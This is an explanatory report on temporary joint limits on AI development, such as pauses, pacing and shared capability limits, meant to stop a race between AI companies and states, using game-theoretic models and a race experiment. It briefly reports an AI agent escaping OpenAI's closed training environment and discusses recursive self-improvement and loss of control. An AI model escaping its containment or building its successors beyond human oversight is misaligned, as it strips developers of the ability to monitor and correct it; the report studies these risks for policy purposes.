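# Temporary joint limits on AI development as a way to stop a capability race

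## What does it mean to hold back together from AI capabilities?

A temporary joint limit on AI development is an agreement among rival companies or states to hold back from developing certain AI capabilities for a time, so that none has to press on for fear of the others. By late 2026 the people running the leading AI companies were asking for limits of roughly this kind while still competing for customers and investors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called within hours of one another for legal rules, shared limits or a global pact to keep humans in control. Several had made similar appeals in September, when the labs also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By early December no new law had followed, and the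 models were still getting stronger.

Why not simply slow down, if they think it wise? In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies gave the usual answer: each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A few terms make the problem easier to state. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as find flaws in software or carry out AI research, as distinct from how anyone uses it. The *frontier* consists of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, including those that companies keep to themselves. A *capability race* is a contest in which each party speeds up development because it expects or fears that the others will. *Restraint* is choosing not to develop or acquire a capability that one could have. (A company that lacks the chips to train a stronger model is not showing restraint.)

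Holding back together means that AI developers jointly and temporarily limit their work on capabilities to stop a race. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B. If only A delays its next training run by six weeks, its lead shrinks to six weeks and B has good reason to continue. If both delay by six weeks, A keeps its three-month lead and each company gets six more weeks for safety work. A permanent ban would also preserve the gap, but both companies would have to give up what they are racing for, whereas a temporary limit only delays it.

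These numbers are close to real ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in autumn 2026, and that Amodei called this a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, meanwhile, was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Joint temporary restraint lies between one company's delay and Sanders's proposal.

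### Where restraint can apply in the making of a model

A developer needs compute, data and algorithms to build a frontier model, along with people who know how to combine them. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems, and algorithms are the methods used to train them. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

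The model is a very large network of simple processing units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, code and images. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. Pre-training often takes the most computation of any stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited a projection that pre-training compute would cost more than $1 billion for some models by 2027.

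Developers then post-train the model, using curated feedback and specialised data to make it good at particular tasks, and deploy it in a product or an internal tool. Its performance can still improve after that, because many recent systems do better on hard problems when they spend more computation on intermediate steps before answering.

Restraint can apply at any of these points. A government could restrict the supply of chips before training begins. A company could delay pre-training, as Anthropic did. It could also finish a model but temporarily keep its own researchers from using it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier may be used to improve its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Or a company could use a model in-house and withhold it from the public.

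How much a joint limit holds back AI capabilities depends heavily on which stage of development it covers. OpenAI's own figures show little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A cap on pre-training would have missed nearly all of that progress, though it would catch more now because pre-training has since improved sharply again. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. With the quality of pre-training held fixed, their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as the best such models' scores rose overall, with a plausible range of 35% to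 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, capping pre-training alone would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that the result carries over.

One practical reason people still focus on limiting pre-training is that it needs a lot of compute, whereas the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the later fine-tuning as labour-intensive. Outsiders can see a data centre more easily than they can see a few hundred engineers improving an existing model.

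### Pause, pacing, shared limit, ban

A *pause*, or *moratorium*, is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a set size. A company that stops training but keeps buying chips is still complying with a pause on training, even if its rivals object to the purchases. OpenAI has said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The pause applied only to OpenAI, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's complaint that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage.

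*Pacing* means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explicitly says that training continues. Companies take adequate time to align their models (make them reliably pursue what people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them; it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei still opposes a pause, however, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

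In practice, pacing and pausing can overlap. Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one. During that wait, one activity stops completely while everything else continues. This could be called pacing or a short pause that recurs with every model, and the label matters little as long as everyone knows which activity has stopped.

A *shared limit* is a measurable line that all parties agree not to cross until a stated condition is met. Altman and Brockman outline one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they also call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They want to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it has enough safeguards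 before passing each threshold. They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin points out that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. A shared limit would also affect companies unequally, because a company that reaches the line without adequate safeguards must in effect pause, while one far below it can carry on as before.

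The narrowest form of restraint is a ban on one capability, and in 2026 the obvious candidate is fully automated AI research. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, in its full form without human guidance. Amodei said in November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might soon be able to. A ban on that one step is attractive because it would leave AI for medicine or office work largely alone. It falls within the subject of this report only if it is temporary, for example if it lasts until researchers can show how to supervise such systems.

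AI capabilities are hard to separate. A system that writes working code can also help to write malicious code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities also sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a developer can create one without intending to. A ban on a capability will therefore usually have to restrict something the developer does control, such as the amount of compute used in a training run or whether the finished model may do research.

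### Developing a capability and acquiring it

Training is only one way to get a capability. A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, which are numbers in a computer file, so anyone who copies the file gets those abilities without paying for the training. A rival or a foreign intelligence service could steal the file. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

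There are also less complete ways to acquire a model's capabilities. A customer can buy access to a model and use it without holding the weights. A competitor can ask it many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, which transfers some of the original's skill. An agreement that covers only development leaves all of these routes open. Suppose A and B stop training above some line, and B then steals A's strongest unreleased model. The race would resume even though B had trained nothing. Securing weights is therefore part of restraint. According to Lotz, Anthropic used its six weeks mainly for this and for improving alignment, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

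Deployment, which means putting a finished model to use, needs separate treatment because a developer can have a capability without using it. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones, which is quite a different demand. Withholding a model from the public prevents both customers and criminals from using its abilities, but the company still has them. For a capability race, use inside the company may matter more than release, because an unreleased model can still write the code for its successor. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and it has also delayed the full internal deployment of one.

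### Who the parties could be

A coalition to hold back AI capabilities could consist of companies, governments or both. The most immediate candidates are the companies at the frontier. On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, along with Hassabis for Google DeepMind, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The other candidates are states, above all the United States and China, because they can compel companies and are themselves competing.

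Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, one company acts alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Frontier companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei accepts that the democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead, so a coalition that leaves out a serious rival can hold back only for a limited time.

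In any such group there is a *leader*, the party with the most capable systems, and a *follower*, the party closest behind it. Their interests differ, and so do the motives critics attribute to them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. Neither objection shows that the danger is imaginary, but both concern the companies' motives. Companies might hold back together merely to protect their position, and from outside that could look much like an attempt to end a race.

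Some organizations involved in a joint limit are not parties to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has assessed Anthropic's, checks whether developers are holding back but does not have to hold back itself. Cloud companies rent some developers the compute they train on and could refuse to, but are not necessarily in the race themselves.

### What rivals need once they have agreed

A company that delays by itself can change its mind at any time, but if A and B hold back together, they have to agree on when they may start again. The *exit condition* is the date, event or finding that relaxes or ends their limit. It could be "six weeks from today" or "when both have shown that people can still monitor what their models do", though they could easily disagree about what counts as showing the second.

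The parties also need *verification*, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide this, following the precedent of supervisors who work inside banks. The danger for A is a *breakout*, in which B secretly or openly advances past the limit. A must discover it early enough to respond. The *response window* is the time a party has to act on a discovered breakout before the advantage gained becomes decisive. The faster AI speeds up its own development, the shorter that window is likely to be, and METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

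Even if nobody cheats, the two companies will change during a pause. Methods and knowledge spread from the leader to followers through published papers and engineers who change jobs. This process, called *diffusion*, may let B catch up with A. Unused potential can also build up, which is called *overhang*. If A and B stop training for a year but keep installing chips, each can begin its next run with far more compute than it had for the last one, and capabilities may jump.

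## Why does a capability race feed itself?

Much of the pressure on companies A and B to race comes from the race itself, which makes a joint pause harder to keep than if the pressure came from outside and stayed constant. When A speeds up, B gains a reason to do the same, customers and investors give A more money for its next model, and A's researchers get better AI tools for building it. These are separate feedback loops, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

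### When a rival speeds up

The first loop is the security dilemma, a familiar problem in international relations. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it plans to attack, and they arm in turn. All of them end up spending a great deal without becoming safer, even if none of them wants a war. AI is particularly prone to this because a model built for office work may also be able to find flaws in another country's networks, so ordinary commercial progress can look threatening from abroad.

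*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Shortly afterwards Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Wu's plan as a reason for the United States not to stop, arguing that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. A Chinese think tank could make the same argument about any large American investment.

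In Roussel and colleagues' game-theoretic model, the fear of a rival's first-mover advantage does the most damage when the two sides are nearly level, because a small burst of speed can then decide who wins. Under some conditions in the model, both sides would rather pause, but these conditions are hardest to meet when the rivals are close and expect a lot from winning.

### Revenue pays for the next model

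The company with the best model attracts customers, and their payments buy compute for its next model. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate moves towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of the revenue rises.

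Investors add to the pressure to race. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent the autumn of 2026 preparing a stock market listing that could be the largest ever. A company asking the public to fund its growth has an obvious reason not to slow down alone. Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, though Anthropic has always hoped that companies would also compete on safety.

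The same revenue figures show that money does not guarantee that the leader stays ahead. OpenAI had more customers, and Anthropic still outgrew it. But a company that can lose its lead in a year has a strong reason to keep racing, so this loop can drive the race even if it never determines who wins.

### AI that helps to build its successor

The third loop is recursive self-improvement. The best public evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in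 one year as in the previous two.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

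Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. More code is not the same as more research, but Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone at least doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute the modelling assumptions behind this estimate. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed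 the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the doubling consistent with what OpenAI has been saying about its own work.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, because faster research also uses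 up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. As easy ideas run out, AI has to help more and more to keep progress at double its old pace.

Faster progress can widen a lead in capability even when the lead in time stays the same. Suppose B follows the same path as A, three months later. Once both are moving at twice the old pace, B is still three months behind, but A now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six, so the gap in capability has doubled. Diffusion may narrow it again. If it does not, B has to worry that catching up later will be harder than catching up now, and this strengthens the first loop.

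METR's result may have a less dramatic explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of posts running since 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so METR may have measured the same one-off gain arriving later at a different company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's reply is presumably in the redacted evidence. It seems safe to conclude that AI now speeds up AI research, but we can't tell from the public figures by how much, or whether the effect is compounding.

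### How racing teams trade away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to connect the speed of a race to its danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

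A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* equally placed teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

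If every team knows every other team's capability, the runner-up can tell whether cutting corners would put it in front. The leader therefore has to drop enough precautions to make the attempt not worth the risk for the runner-up. The leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by *e*. A leader only 0.25 ahead of a bitter rival has a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. In the intermediate case, where each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks.

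The formulas give the following chances of disaster for bitter rivals (*e* = 1) when skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping all precautions (µ = 2):

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Neither pattern always holds. Adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat all the others. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

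The result about knowledge complicates the case for putting evaluators inside the labs. Anthropic redacted details that could speed up other developers, but in this model the danger comes from knowing how close the race is, and rivals can learn something about that from METR's published estimate. However, evaluators can also report on safety, and a team that can see its rival taking precautions may have less reason to drop its own. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to do better than the equilibrium.

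The model's results depend heavily on the assumptions that the first AI settles the race, only the winner can cause a disaster, each team's capability is fixed, and all teams dislike one another equally. The assumption that every precaution slows a team down is also doubtful, because customers pay for reliable models. But the teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, while real teams may underestimate it and cut precautions further.

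### What people did in a race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the decisions of 338 people recruited online, whose average age was 28.5. Of these participants, 44% were South African. Each represented a company racing against one other company.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. However, a setback could wipe out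 everything the winner had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe about 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

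The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had just done so, which is a small-scale example of the first feedback loop. The effect of being behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The pattern disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these effects only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

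The payoffs also show how large the risk of a setback must be to stop a race between two players who each choose Safe or Unsafe and stick to it. Over the expected nine rounds, two Safe players get 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe, that player wins the race and gets 121.6 points unless a setback erases them, so switching is no longer worthwhile once the maximum risk reaches about 0.515. If both are Unsafe, each gets 68 points barring a setback, while a player who alone switches to Safe loses the race and gets 5.4, so switching to Safe is worthwhile only if the maximum risk is above about 0.921.

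When the risk is below 0.515, the only stable outcome is for both players to play Unsafe. Above 0.921, the only stable outcome is for both to play Safe. Between these levels both outcomes are stable, and each player does best by matching the other. The 60% and 90% groups were both in this middle range, which may be why the extra risk made no difference. Two Safe players do better than two Unsafe ones once the risk passes about 0.132, but until it reaches 0.515, each would be tempted to switch to Unsafe.

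These thresholds hold only when players are limited to the two fixed strategies. If players can also copy their rival's last move, always playing Safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels tested, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In the game, the setback hurts only the winner, but an AI disaster could hurt everyone, so the thresholds do not show how high the risk of a shared catastrophe would have to be to stop real companies.

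### Is winning decisive?

In both the model and the experiment, coming first is worth a great deal. Roussel and colleagues credit Leonard Dung, one of their co-authors, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum with important challenges to the assumption that winning the race brings a decisive advantage. There are good reasons to doubt it. A better model makes a state more powerful only once the state puts it to work in its factories, laboratories and armed forces, and rivals can copy or steal the model in the meantime. A loser with nuclear weapons could still deter the winner. Leads have also changed hands among companies. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI dominated the frontier for a while after 2024, and Anthropic then caught up and replaced it.

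If second place is survivable, a rival's progress is less of a threat and the first loop weakens. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to lower enmity (*e*). Halving *e* cuts the risk for two fully informed teams in the table from 42% to 23%. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

The third loop is the main reason to think the next lead could last. Earlier leads changed hands, but people still did most of the research then. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's deliberately naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and a lead of a few months at that point might be decisive. A government convinced that the winner takes everything will race whether or not that is true.

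## When is it in a rival's own interest to hold back?

A company that fears its rival may still do better by pausing than by racing, depending on how much it could win, how bad a disaster would be and what it expects the rival to do. In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B each choose whether to race or pause without knowing the other's choice. If both pause, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing, but there is a 15% chance of a disaster, in which neither gets anything and each loses C. If both race, each gets 50 on average, but the chance of disaster rises to 25% because both are cutting corners.

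If A races alone, it can expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15C, or 85 − 0.15C. If A pauses while B races, it can expect −0.15C, because it runs the same risk with no chance of the prize. If both race, each can expect 0.75 × 50 − 0.25C, or 37.5 − 0.25C. The table gives A's expected payoff for disasters of three sizes.

| | C = 100 | C = 300 | C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B pauses | 70 | 40 | 10 |
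| A pauses, B races | −15 | −45 | −75 |
| Both race | 12.5 | −37.5 | −87.5 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This outcome is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for anyone.

When C is 100, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 70 instead of 50 if B pauses, and 12.5 instead of −15 if B races. The same goes for B, so both race and get 12.5 each, although they could have had 50 each by both pausing. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game devised in 1950 by two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each gains by betraying the other even though both would do better if they stayed silent.

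When C is 300, A still prefers to race if B races, but now prefers to pause if B pauses. Racing together and pausing together are both stable, and both companies prefer the joint pause. This is a *trust game*, also called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will settle for a rabbit if unsure that the other will turn up. When C is 500, A does better by pausing even if B races.

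By the same calculation, pausing is the best reply to a pause when 50 exceeds 85 − 0.15C, or when C is above about 233. Pausing is also the best reply to racing when −0.15C exceeds 37.5 − 0.25C, or when C is above 375. So only racing is stable below 233, both outcomes are stable from 233 to 375, and only pausing is stable above 375.

In the middle range, how much A needs to trust B before pausing depends heavily on C. At C = 300, A should pause if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that B will. That threshold rises to 93% at C = 240 and falls to 7% at C = 360.

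The upper boundary exists only because a second racer adds to the danger. If the risk stayed at 15% regardless of how many companies raced, A would never want to pause alone, no matter how large C was, because pausing would not reduce the risk. So a company that believes "it will happen with or without us" can greatly fear a disaster and still race.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust problem and not a prisoner's dilemma, because a government confident of its rival's restraint would rather not build superintelligence at all. The paper borrows its assumptions from people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about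 survival. If so, a state that is about to lose has good reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project is finished. A system that can defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each side if both hold back, 2 for a side that races alone, 1 each if both race and 0 for a side that holds back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will do the same. That low threshold depends largely on the chosen payoffs. A state that values racing alone at 12 instead of 2 is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever its rival does.

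Another of their examples shows how a state can race while taking the danger seriously. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises can change this, because no penalty for breaking one is large enough when a state's survival is at stake. Verification would leave the payoffs unchanged, but it could lower the chance that China builds superintelligence. If inspections brought that chance below 10%, stopping would become the safer choice.

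Abraham and colleagues give a rule for telling a prisoner's dilemma from a trust game. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, and each can proceed carefully or accelerate. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. A careful country has a chance *x*, less than a half, of beating one that accelerates. Acceleration by either country adds risk, with an expected harm of *c* to both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust game if it is smaller. For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and *x* is a quarter, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.25 × 80 = 20 before subtracting the harm from added risk. Restraint is then stable only if that expected harm is more than 20.

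Repetition can give rivals a reason to hold back even when the rule points to a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and, until it does, each country benefits more from careful development than from mutual acceleration. As AGI gets closer, the countries have less future cooperation to lose, so the threat becomes weaker. Two countries that have restrained each other for years could start racing as AGI approaches.

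*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely doom has to be before a joint pause is stable. Its model assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom, the threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had put the necessary risk at well over 50%. In this model, even a 50% threshold would require doom to be only as bad as winning is good. One reader replied that some leaders might see it that way if they expect AI to save them from ageing and death.

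Ash has a better argument about timing. A state can keep nuclear weapons in reserve to retaliate with, but a state that has stopped building AI has no way to respond when a rival's secret project succeeds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considers a stable treaty unlikely because breakout is too easy. Neither point makes the race a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is high, since even a state certain it could cheat successfully would not want to build something that will probably kill it. But both points mean that each side needs a lot of trust before it will stop.

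Other models are more pessimistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes conditions under which the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, though it acknowledges that the outcome of formal race models depends on the parameters. Its more interesting argument is that leaders may regard falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and an AI catastrophe as something that might happen later. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from the related puzzle of why the United States and China are speeding up when the standard theory of investment recommends waiting if the outcome is very uncertain.

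Statements by the heads of AI companies do not settle whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that as well. But people in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. To settle the question, we would need to know whether a company would still hold back if it could race unnoticed while the others kept their word, and interviews are poor evidence of that.

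### When one side is ahead

The companies in the worked example are equals, so it doesn't show what a follower might do if the leader stopped. Roussel and colleagues cover this case in their May 2026 model of two states. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when coming second is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. *C* is again the cost of losing control of the AI, now measured against a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often a state that is behind wins anyway.

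Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races. A racing state gains 0.15 in speed, measured on the same scale as the capability gap, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe for both states.

Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, a state will also pause if *C* exceeds *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/0.15 − 1. If its rival races, it will pause if *C* exceeds 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/0.15 − 1. A leader has a smaller *q*, so both of its thresholds are lower.

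The combinations produce four "worlds". Under the formulas, evenly matched rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 are in Preemption when *C* is below about 1.6, and racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where a joint race and a joint pause are both stable. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the speed it would give up by pausing, both race when *C* is below about 1.4 and both pause when it is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader would probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The follower would have only a 12% chance of winning if both paused, but racing against a paused leader raises this to 38%. A leader that stops first, hoping to set an example, may instead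 give its rival a chance to overtake.

A lead does help rule out a race. Level rivals can get stuck in one until *C* reaches 8.9, but when one side leads by 0.2, a joint pause becomes the only stable outcome at 3.6. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 also helps. It lowers the two thresholds for level rivals to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that it will win by cutting corners.

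The 15% risk is hard to defend as a measurement. Roussel and colleagues chose it from within a spread of survey results: the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was often around 5%, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an older sample put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The survey questions were also about the danger from AI in general, whereas the model's figure should cover only the extra danger from racing instead of pausing.

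Lowering the figure to 5% moves the thresholds for level rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.9 and 5.2. This makes a joint pause harder to keep stable, but it also makes a joint race easier to rule out. Both changes occur because the formulas use the same number for the danger of racing and the speed it gains, so they assume that a less dangerous race is also a less effective way to win.

The model also assumes that a pause solves the safety problem completely, which is the most favourable assumption possible about a temporary limit. In its payoffs, if both states pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The case for a pause would be weaker if some of the danger remained.

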